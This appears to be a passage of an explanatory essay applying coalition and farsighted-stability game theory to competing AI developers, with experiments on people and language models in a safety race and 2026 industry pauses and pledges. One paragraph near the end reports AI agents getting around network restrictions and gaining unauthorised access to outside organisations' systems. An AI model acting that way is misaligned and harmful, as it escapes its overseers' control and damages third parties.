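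The largest consistent set is much wider. It contains every outcome that gives each player at least 1, including one in which both choose a care level of only 0.1 and get 1.3 each. The players could move together to full care and get 4 each. But the second player might then cut its care to 0.3, which would raise its own payoff to 4.7 and leave the first with 1.2, less than the 1.3 it started with. The first player refuses the move to full care because it fears this.

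If players can only move alone, farsighted stable sets don't narrow down the outcomes much either. There are infinitely many such sets, and every outcome that gives each player a payoff of at least 1 belongs to some set. Every set includes the outcome in which neither player takes any care.

Suzuki and Muto conclude that the largest consistent set gives no useful prediction in such games, while the farsighted stable set with joint moves gives a precise one. Each stable set is precise, but there are many of them, and across them one player's care can be anywhere from just over one quarter to complete. If developers can choose their level of safety spending freely, foresight and joint moves can rule out mutual neglect in nearly all the stable sets, but they don't determine how much each developer will spend.

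## How much foresight do these concepts assume, and is it believable?

Some solution concepts require much more knowledge and foresight from a developer than others do. The table ranks four ways of reasoning from least foresight to most.

| Way of reasoning | What a developer has to work out | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Who is doing best now | Rivals' choices and results |
| Nash equilibrium | Its best choice, given its rivals' choices | Its own payoffs and its rivals' choices |
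| Subgame perfection | What everyone would do at each later turn | The order of moves, what each player can see, and everyone's payoffs |
| Farsighted sets | Where the moves will stop | How everyone ranks the outcomes, who can act with whom, what each group can change, and where others expect the moves to stop |

Imitation takes no foresight. If C alone is fast in the basic three-developer example, it gets 4 and the other two get 1 each, so a developer that copies the most successful rival turns fast too. A developer can apply the Nash test without knowing its rivals' payoffs if it can see what they are doing. Otherwise, it has to infer their choices from their payoffs.

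Subgame perfection is much more demanding. When three developers each choose between careful and fast in every round, ten rounds can produce more than a billion histories, and the players' plans have to be best responses after every one. Markov strategies reduce the work because they depend only on the present state. Coalition-proof equilibrium is also easier to calculate, because an analyst can start with single players and work up to larger groups.

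Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, explain that players in models of farsighted stability can't reason backwards from the end, because there is no fixed order of moves and no last move. To judge whether a move would benefit them, players need to know which outcomes would last, but that depends on which moves are beneficial. A stable set deals with this circularity by testing a whole set of outcomes at once.

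Small errors about rivals can leave a farsighted developer worse off. Suppose each careful developer adds 1.4 to everybody's payoff, all three developers are careful, and they can only move alone. One of them, C, gets 1.2. If C wrongly believes that its rivals value each careful developer at 1.6, it expects them to stay careful without it, so it switches to fast to collect 2.8. But staying careful would leave each rival with −0.2, so they switch to fast too, and C ends up with 0.

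### Who decides what outsiders get?

Harsanyi's version of the farsighted stable set lets a group that moves choose the payoffs of players outside it. Ray and Vohra (2015) object in *The Farsighted Stable Set* that no group has this power.

The objection matters once developers can sign binding agreements and pay one another. In the basic example, full caution produces a total of 9, a pair on its own produces 2, and a lone developer gets 0 if the others race. Suppose that the developers have agreed on 3 each, but C wants 7. Harsanyi's rule allows the following chain:

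1. C walks out with 0 and assigns all 9 to A.
2. B, who now has 0, walks out as well and assigns all 9 to C.
3. A and B, who both have 0, form a pair and take 1 each, which leaves 7 for C.

Everyone who moves gains by the end, so the unequal division indirectly dominates the equal one. But once C has left, A and B can produce only 2 between them, so no one has 9 to assign.

Ray and Vohra's 2013 working version cites a theorem by Béal and colleagues, which implies that Harsanyi's rule excludes every division that gives each smaller group more than it could get on its own. Ray and Vohra instead let a group decide only its own members' payoffs, and then every such division, including 3 each, forms a farsighted stable set by itself. The examples in which developers only declare themselves careful or fast don't have this problem, because a group there changes only its own declarations.

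The figure of 0 for a lone developer still depends on an assumption about how the other two react. *A farsighted stable set for partition function games* (Chander, 2015) extends the concept to games in which a group's payoff depends on how the outsiders organise themselves.

### Moves that help but are not the best

Indirect dominance requires every mover to gain by the end of the chain, but a mover might have gained more by doing something else. Vohra and Ray (2018), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, illustrate this with two players who start with 1 each. If player 1 leaves this position, player 2 chooses between 10 for each player and 20 for itself and nothing for player 1. The farsighted stable set excludes the starting position, because player 1 could leave it in the hope of getting 10. But player 2 would take the 20, so player 1 should stay.

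The largest consistent set gives the right answer here because it allows for player 1's fear of the bad ending. It gives the wrong answer if player 2's payoff of 20 is changed to 5. Player 2 would then choose the outcome that gives each player 10, yet the starting position still counts as stable under the largest consistent set. Dutta and Vohra call both the optimism of farsighted stable sets and the pessimism of the largest consistent set "ad hoc".

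They replace both with one forecast that all players share. For every outcome, the forecast specifies whether anyone will move, who, and to where. They also require maximality, meaning that the group expected to move has no alternative that would leave all its members better off in the end. A stricter version extends this requirement to any other group that includes at least one of the expected movers. Vohra and Ray's version, the strictest, extends it to every group.

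Requiring all developers to share one forecast changes the result for the basic example with joint moves. The largest consistent set included both full caution and the outcomes with two careful developers, but these can't all be stable under the same forecast. If everyone expects A and B to stay careful while C is fast, C will abandon full caution to get a payoff of 4. If everyone instead expects that arrangement to break up, it isn't stable.

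Maximality also casts doubt on the chain in which A and B turn fast, dropping from 1 to 0, so that all three can then turn careful and get 3 each. Once everyone is fast, C might do better by refusing to join. If C can refuse once and for all, the chain fails, because A and B will turn careful without C to get 1 instead of 0. C then gets 4, and A and B are back where they started.

The chain survives if C's refusal is never final. If everyone expects every arrangement short of full caution to break up, A and B would go fast again after C refused, and C would never get to keep its 4. Since no group can change where the moves end, none has a better move, and the chain passes even the strictest test. The opposite forecast, in which C always ends up as the free-rider, passes for the same reason. Dutta and Vohra prove that a farsighted stable set passes their stricter test if all its outcomes give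 the same payoffs. Maximality therefore doesn't determine whether this example ends in full caution or with a free-rider, and the theory doesn't explain how the developers would come to share one forecast rather than the other.

Vohra and Ray show that many farsighted stable sets in negotiation games already pass the strictest test. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a step in the 2019 proof and gave an extra condition that repairs it. These results cover games in which a group's payoff doesn't depend on outsiders, so they don't apply directly to a shared hazard.

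When players share a forecast, there may also be no stable set. Dutta and Vohra describe a three-player game in which some pair always gains by moving to another outcome, much like the developers that kept changing partners in an exclusive research alliance. That game has neither a farsighted stable set nor a stable set under a shared forecast. In *Farsighted Stability with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Bloch and van den Nouweland (2017) let players expect different sequences of moves and find that a stable set then always exists.

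### Looking only a few steps ahead

Players may be neither blind to later moves nor able to foresee all of them. Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Stability of Networks under Level-K Farsightedness*, study players who form links with one another and look at most K steps ahead. A set of networks is level-K farsightedly stable if it meets three conditions:

- The likely consequences deter players from leaving the set.
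- From any network outside the set, players can reach it through improving chains of at most K steps each.
- No smaller set within it meets the first two conditions.

Herings and colleagues prove that such a set always exists, whereas a farsighted stable set may not. Their later paper, *Stability of networks under horizon-K farsightedness*, introduces a concept that covers the range from complete myopia to complete foresight.

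When developers can only move alone, two careful developers in the basic three-developer example both stay careful if each looks two steps ahead, but not if each looks only one step ahead. Getting out of a race takes more foresight. In the version with a bonus for unanimous care, the first developer to leave all-fast must foresee three moves, its own and one by each rival, because any shorter chain leaves somebody worse off. With ten developers, it would have to foresee ten moves. *Horizon-K Farsightedness in Criminal Networks*, by Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, similarly finds that in a model with *n* members, a horizon of *n* − 1 steps is enough to make the complete network stable.

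The application closest to competing AI developers is in *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2022), which studies firms that form research alliances. If the firms look at least two steps ahead but not indefinitely, splitting into two groups of nearly equal size is stable. The prediction is different under full foresight, so an analyst who overestimates the firms' foresight would expect the wrong alliances.

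### What people foresee in the laboratory

In *Limited farsightedness in network formation* (2016), Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues tested foresight on 288 students in groups of four. Each group started with no links. The computer repeatedly picked two students, who could form a link if both agreed. If they were already linked, either could cut the link. The game ended when all four were satisfied, or at random after 25 steps, and students were paid only for the final network. Each group played three times, and everyone could see the payoffs for every possible network.

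The experimenters set the payoffs so that people who looked only one step ahead would never form a link, while farsighted people would build a network. The shape of that network would differ across the three versions of the game.

| Farsighted prediction | Groups | Chain that could tempt someone to leave it | Groups that ended there | Groups that ended with no links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four linked to one another | 36 | None | About 70% by the last game | Under 20% by the last game |
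| Three linked, one left out | 18 | Three steps, with little to gain | About 70% by the last game | Under 20% by the last game |
| All four in a line | 18 | Two steps | About 20% | About 50% |

Groups reached the line almost as often as they reached the predicted networks in the other versions, but most then left it. Someone in the middle of the line could cut a link and hope to return at one of the better-paid ends. That cut allowed other changes, and many groups ended up with no links. Kirchsteiger and colleagues conclude that people noticed they could gain in a few steps but missed the longer chain of reactions that should have deterred them.

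Neither fairness nor resistance to group moves explains the pattern. The version that left one person out had unequal payoffs and a predicted network that a group of three could improve on, yet it did about as well as the version with equal payoffs. The conclusion also depended on how many versions were tested. *Myopic or Farsighted?*, the 2011 report on the experiment, claimed support for farsighted stability. After running the two versions with unequal payoffs in 2012, the researchers rejected both full myopia and full foresight.

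In *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019) paid 144 participants for every second that a network lasted. Participants played 30-second rounds in groups of three and could change links at any time. In one game, two linked people earned 30 points each per second. Either could briefly earn more by also linking to the third person, but that would give the other two a reason to link as well, and everyone would then earn 22.

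This single link survived from one second to the next 68 per cent of the time. Someone looking only one step ahead would have abandoned it, so its survival is evidence of some foresight. But the complete network in the same game, which even shortsighted people had no reason to leave, survived 92 per cent of the time. About 4 per cent of single links lasted at least 15 seconds, compared with 19 per cent of complete networks. The gap narrowed as people gained experience.

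Cautious concepts also predicted behaviour better than optimistic ones in a second game, where cutting a link in the complete network could leave a person better or worse off, depending on which link someone else cut next. Optimistic concepts predicted that the complete network would break up, but it survived 79 per cent of the time. Two cautious concepts identified all the networks in both games that were more likely to last than not. A version of the largest consistent set did less well because it also included networks with two links, which showed no reliable tendency to last.

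Carrillo and Gaduh (2021), in *Dynamics and stability of social and economic networks*, found that participants in groups of six mostly made choices that were rational one step ahead, although some were more sophisticated than others. These experiments gave people complete payoff tables and few rivals, which should make foresight easier than it is in an AI race. But a company has specialist staff and can spend months on a decision that a student makes in seconds. Given these results, a careful developer foreseeing one rival's retaliation is more plausible than A and B giving up their payoffs to set off a longer chain.

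### Foresight in climate treaties

Economists have applied farsighted stability to climate treaties, which resemble safety agreements because countries outside a treaty benefit from the signatories' emissions cuts. Suppose ten identical countries each choose how much to cut emissions. A cut of *q* costs the country making it *q*²/2 and is worth *q* to each of the ten. An outsider cuts by 1, and each of *k* signatories cuts by *k*, because signatories count the benefit to all members. Countries join or leave one at a time, and a country that would get the same either way stays out.

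| Signatories | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider | Stable one step ahead? | Stable with full foresight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 22 | 39.5 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 50 | – | No | No |

If one country leaves the treaty of nine, two more will follow, and the treaty will shrink to six. The first country to leave would end up with a payoff of 39.5, less than the 41.5 it had as a signatory. It stays only if it foresees both later departures. If it expected the other eight to stay, it would expect 65.5 and leave. If it foresaw just one departure, it would expect 51.5 and still leave.

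Published models give similar results. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements: The Role of Foresight*, find that farsighted countries can sustain much larger treaties than the cartel test allows, though these treaties are not always efficient. Osmani and Tol (2009), in *Toward Farsightedly Stable International Environmental Agreements*, use estimated costs and benefits for 16 world regions and find that farsightedly stable coalitions improve welfare and the environment more than coalitions that pass the cartel test.

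De Zeeuw (2008) is less optimistic in *Dynamic effects on the stability of international environmental agreements*. Patient countries that play the same game repeatedly can sustain large treaties by threatening to stop cooperating. But when their choices also change the state of the environment, only small treaties last, unless emissions do little harm compared with the cost of cutting them. AI developers are closer to the second case because each period of racing leaves them with more capable systems.

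Foresight offers less protection in an AI race than in these treaty models. A country that leaves a climate treaty saves money, but a developer that leaves a safety agreement might gain a decisive lead. In the basic example, A cooperates with B because switching to fast development would eventually lower A's payoff from 1 to 0. If a head start could win A a prize worth 20 before B responded, A would switch if its chance of winning were just over 5 per cent.

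The other difference is that developers may not survive a period of punishment. A and B's plan to go fast until C agrees to be careful does them no extra harm if they only change their declarations. If they actually have to race, they risk a disaster before C gives in. Suppose each would lose 20 in a disaster and get 3 from full caution once C gives in. A and B would then do better to keep their payoffs of 1 if the risk of disaster were above about 8.7 per cent.

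## Do people, AI models and the developers behave as the concepts predict?

The laboratory tests of foresight used abstract games about forming links. Two studies from 2026 come closer to AI development by having players choose between safe and unsafe development in a race. The players are people in one study and language models in the other. Both studies build on a model in which players have no foresight and copy whoever is doing better.

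### A race in which players copy success

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) imagine many developers that race in pairs for supremacy in a field of AI. In each round, a safe developer pays for precautions and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances *s* steps (*s* > 1). The two share a small benefit every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

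Players use one of three strategies. Two are always safe and always unsafe. The third, conditionally safe, starts safe and then copies its rival's previous choice. From time to time, a player compares its payoff *f* with another player's payoff *g*. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, assume that it adopts the other's strategy with probability

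1/(1 + e^(−β(g − f))).

If β is 0, payoffs don't matter and the player in effect tosses a coin. If β is large, the player copies almost any strategy that earns more. Players also occasionally switch at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

The table applies their payoff formulas to a short race in which unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. The prize is worth 100 times the number of rounds a safe player needs to finish the race. Payoffs are averages per round.

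| Risk *p* | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Game | Strategy that imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121.9 | 0.6 | 61.6 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 50% | 51 | 76.2 | 0.6 | 38.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 51 | 45.7 | 0.6 | 23.1 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 51 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 7.7 | Stag hunt | Safe |

Biologists have a solution concept for populations of this kind. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a few players who try something else do worse and so fail to spread. Write u(A, B) for the payoff to strategy A against strategy B. Then A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B, either

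u(A, A) > u(B, A), or u(A, A) = u(B, A) and u(A, B) > u(B, B).

When everyone uses an evolutionarily stable strategy, the result is a Nash equilibrium. But a Nash equilibrium isn't always evolutionarily stable, because another strategy can do equally well and spread by chance.

If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, always unsafe is evolutionarily stable in every row of the table. Always safe is stable in the last two rows, and more generally when *p* is above 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 67 per cent here. At 70 per cent, both strategies are stable, but imitation favours the unsafe one. An unsafe newcomer among safe players earns 45.7 against their 51, a gap small enough that the unsafe strategy can spread if a few players copy it by chance. A safe newcomer among unsafe players is much further behind, earning 0.6 against their 23.1.

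For a large population, the comparison comes down to risk dominance, so imitation favours safety only if it pays better against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. When the prize is large, this requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*). All players being safe pays more than all being unsafe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. With *s* = 1.5, these conditions create three zones:

- **Below 33 per cent:** Players earn more if all are unsafe, and imitation leads them there. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone.
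- **Between 33 and 78 per cent:** Players would earn more if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. This is the dilemma zone.
- **Above 78 per cent:** Players earn more if all are safe, and imitation leads them there. This is the compliance zone.

"Earn more" refers to the developers' own payoffs. The public might prefer safety well inside the innovation zone. The boundaries stay the same, though, if a setback also hurts the other players in the race.

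The conditionally safe strategy makes no difference in a short race, because a rival that is unsafe from the start gains a lead in the first round and keeps it. The repeated three-developer example had the same weakness when one developer's lead could settle the whole contest. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, find that reciprocity works when the prize is so distant that the benefits of each round matter more than the prize. A conditionally safe player then loses only one round before it matches an unsafe rival. They also find that the dilemma zone widens as more teams join each race, because at least one of them is then more likely to be unsafe and win.

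Safe players can do better if they can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting them or refusing to share staff and knowledge. Han and colleagues assume that punishing a rival also slows the punisher. If punishment stops both players completely, imitation favours safety throughout the dilemma zone when the prize is large. But punishment can also suppress risk-taking in the innovation zone, where the players would gain from taking risks. Rewarding safe players avoids that problem.

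The model suits a large population better than frontier AI. Han and colleagues' calculations use 100 players that race one another repeatedly, whereas frontier AI has a handful of companies in what may be a single race. These companies have few finished races to learn from, and they cannot copy the winner of the current race until it ends.

### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a version of this game online. The researchers recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in one race against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe option, which moved their company 1 step, and an unsafe one, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's earlier choices, progress and accumulated risk. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance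 of ending after each further round. The company in front won 100 points, worth £2.

Only a player who finished first, alone or tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe.

If each player must be always safe or always unsafe, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe when the maximum risk is below 51.5 per cent, and for both to be safe when it is above about 92 per cent. Between those thresholds, both outcomes are equilibria. This range is wide because a player facing a safe opponent expects 121.6 points from being unsafe, before allowing for a setback, and 59 from being safe, while a safe player facing an unsafe opponent gets only 5.4.

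The table compares these predictions with what people did. It also includes equilibria for a game with two conditional strategies, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe, both of which then copy the rival. The imitation column gives the share of unsafe choices that *Humans Are More Diverse* calculates for players who nearly always copy whatever earns more.

| Maximum risk | Equilibria, unconditional strategies | Equilibria with conditional strategies | Unsafe choices under strong imitation | Unsafe choices by people, from round 2 |
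|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both unsafe | Both start unsafe | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | Both safe; both unsafe | Both start unsafe | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Both safe; both unsafe | Both start safe | 1.9% | 56.4% |

At 10 per cent, being unsafe was clearly more profitable, but more than a third of people's choices were still safe. That counts against the Nash prediction at the level where it is least ambiguous. People chose the unsafe option somewhat less often at the two higher levels, which is the direction of change the prediction implies.

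The data did not support the preregistered prediction that people would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60. With only unconditional strategies, Nash equilibrium predicts no difference, because both levels have the same two equilibria. Risk dominance does predict a difference. Against a rival equally likely to be always safe or always unsafe, safety becomes the better choice at a maximum risk of about 66 per cent, but people did not switch to safety at that point.

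The conditional strategies also predict a large difference, and their equilibria depend heavily on the rule that only winners face a setback. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who is unsafe once and then safe wins the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk, and expects about 99 points instead of the 59 from staying safe throughout. Always safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three levels. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and gets 16.6 points without any risk, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival from the start. This player loses on purpose, which would make no sense if a setback also hurt the loser.

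*Falling Behind* also fits the imitation model to the data. In the best fit, payoffs have so little influence on copying that a strategy earning 50 points more than another has only a 62 per cent chance of being copied when the two are compared. The simulated players also switch strategies at random 5 per cent of the time. With that much noise, the model can come close to the averages, but this is weak evidence that people imitate success, especially since each participant played only one race and never saw how other pairs fared.

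People did respond to their rivals. After a round in which a player had chosen safely, the odds that the player's next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had been unsafe. This resembles conditional strategies in repeated games more than a fixed choice made once. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. An analysis that allows for this puts the figure at about 1.3, which is no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

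The finding in the paper's title is even less robust. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each additional step a participant was ahead. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when first-round choices were excluded. After a round in which the participant had been unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Averaged across all situations, position had no significant effect. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

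A laggard who gambles does fit the theory. Stafford and colleagues' model of rival states produced the same behaviour, and in this game a player who is behind faces no setback unless it catches up. Before racing, participants chose among six bets that ranged from a sure payment to a large gamble, but the attitudes to risk shown by these choices did not predict how they raced.

### Language models in the same race

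*Humans Are More Diverse* ran the two-player race with seven language models, each playing against itself. Five were small, fast models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. The table shows how the five smaller models responded to risk.

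| Model | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The two OpenAI models hardly responded to risk, or did so without a clear direction, while the Gemini models became safer as risk rose. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option when the risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. It chose the unsafe option 33 per cent of the time on average, so if its races were divided evenly among the three risk levels, it was also almost always safe at 60 per cent. Its choices would then match one of the Nash equilibria for unconditional strategies at every risk level, unlike those of people or the other models in the table.

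GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe in 54 per cent of its early choices, close to the human figure, but it played very differently. The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of what people did next, yet it barely helped predict what this model did. People also varied more. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into just three.

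It is unclear how well any of the models understood the game. The researchers ran their full comprehension test on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when updating the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs. Its share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story told around the same rules. Equilibrium predictions assume that players know their payoffs, so the choices of a model that can't calculate them don't test those predictions.

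Instructions had an even larger effect. Telling a model that its company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, instead of highly averse to it, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results may therefore reflect the prompt more than any consistent strategy.

Only the two OpenAI models played with more than one rival, in 180 races of three to five companies. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model shows the steady increase that Han and colleagues' result about larger groups might lead us to expect. But adding a company also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the prompt, so the study can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

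Position in the race affected GPT-5-nano's choices but hardly affected the other model's. Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When instructed to be more tolerant of risk, it was unsafe more often when leading than when last, possibly because a player that is often unsafe moves faster and so tends to be in front.

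### What these games leave out

In both studies, a setback hit only the player that took the risk, so the studies can't show whether companies would hold back to avoid a disaster that would hurt everyone, which is the main concern in most models of the AI race. People played for a few pounds over about ten rounds, and they knew the exact payoffs and each other's progress. Companies decide through managers, staff and investors, often without knowing the payoffs or their rivals' progress.

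Participants also couldn't talk, sign agreements or change strategies together. The experiments can therefore test Nash equilibrium and simple conditional strategies, but not coalition-proof equilibrium, the core or farsighted moves by groups. For those concepts, the only evidence about frontier developers is what the companies have done.

### Policies and lone pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy so that a decision to pause would depend on its lead over competitors. This is a Markov strategy, because it responds to the capability gap and not to how rivals have behaved. It resembles the leader's strategy in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is to take only as much care as its lead allows. It fits less well with Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which even firms that are level wait for safety to catch up. It also counts against using the basic three-developer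 example to describe Anthropic's payoffs, since a developer in that example would be fast whatever its lead. But the policy is only a stated plan, and it could be tested only when Anthropic had both a clear lead and a reason to pause.

Developers had reasons to stop that summer. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

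Both companies paused some of their training afterwards, without an agreement that others would do the same. With the payoffs in the basic example, neither would have paused, because being careful alone lowers a developer's payoff from 0 to −1. But a small private benefit is enough to reverse this. If pausing also saved the company 1.5 in repairs, lawsuits or lost customers, it would get 0.5 by pausing and 0 by continuing. Pausing would then be its best response even if no rival followed, and Nash equilibrium would be enough to explain it.

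Several motives could produce the same pause. They differ in what should happen next.

| Motive for a lone pause | Does it depend on rivals pausing? | When the pause should end |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the company itself | No | When it has fixed the fault |
| Reputation | Only if customers or staff compare companies | When continuing no longer looks careless |
| Expected regulation | Only if restraint by the whole industry would prevent a law | When the law arrives or the threat of it passes |
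| An invitation to rivals | Yes | When it becomes clear that they won't follow |

Only the last motive involves foresight about rivals. It would match the first move in the version of the example with a bonus for unanimous care, where one developer accepts a loss because it expects the others to join. The companies paused after security failures of their own, so the first motive is the simplest explanation, but a company may have several motives at once.

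Two pauses close together would not show that one company was responding to the other, since both may have reacted to the same news. Competition law makes this harder to judge because it gives a company reason to present its restraint as an independent decision, even if it hopes rivals will match it.

### Pledges and the September accord

In September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, although Hassabis thought the details still needed work.

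Altman's response looks like conditional cooperation, in which one player takes a step and another matches it. It would also make sense in a stag hunt, where developers need evidence that the others will be careful. Evaluators could make pacing easier to sustain by revealing hidden progress, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But both companies could give evaluators access and still race as fast as before, so matching this promise is little evidence that either would match a promise to slow down.

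Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the leaders of the largest laboratories say the pace is too fast and that none of them can slow it alone. Leaders might say this in any equilibrium that nobody likes, whether it is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma or the worse one of a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a company would stay slow if it were sure that its rivals were slow too, and no company has yet been in that situation. The companies' investments may be pushing them toward the prisoner's dilemma by making a long pause more expensive. The news outlet The Information put Anthropic's agreements for computing power at up to $517 billion over eleven months, many of them commitments lasting years.

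Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry does not need to slow down together. He may believe the danger is small. In the example with the bonus, one developer with that belief is enough to make all-fast the only equilibrium. But a developer that took the danger seriously might make the same statement if it hoped to benefit from the others' restraint, as the outsider to a two-party agreement does in the basic example.

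Meta nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, as did five other companies. The accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, going faster is just as profitable for a lab after signing as before, so the race continues at the same speed and a lab that opposes a slowdown can still sign. The audits could reduce risk by increasing safety effort.

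The six signatures do not necessarily contradict the cartel test, which predicted that only two of the three developers in the basic example would sign. The agreement in that example required members to give up something of value to be careful. The accord leaves each company free to race, and signing it may improve a company's reputation or reduce the pressure for stricter laws. If so, each company gains by signing regardless of what the others do, and Nash equilibrium alone would predict that they all sign.

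An accord that capped capability research would be a better test. If some developers signed and the rest kept racing, that would support the cartel test. If all of them signed and one later left, the others' reaction would matter more than the departure. The delta-core assumes that they would stay careful, while the gamma-core assumes that their agreement would collapse. Gan's calculations suggest that they might keep an agreement but relax its limits.
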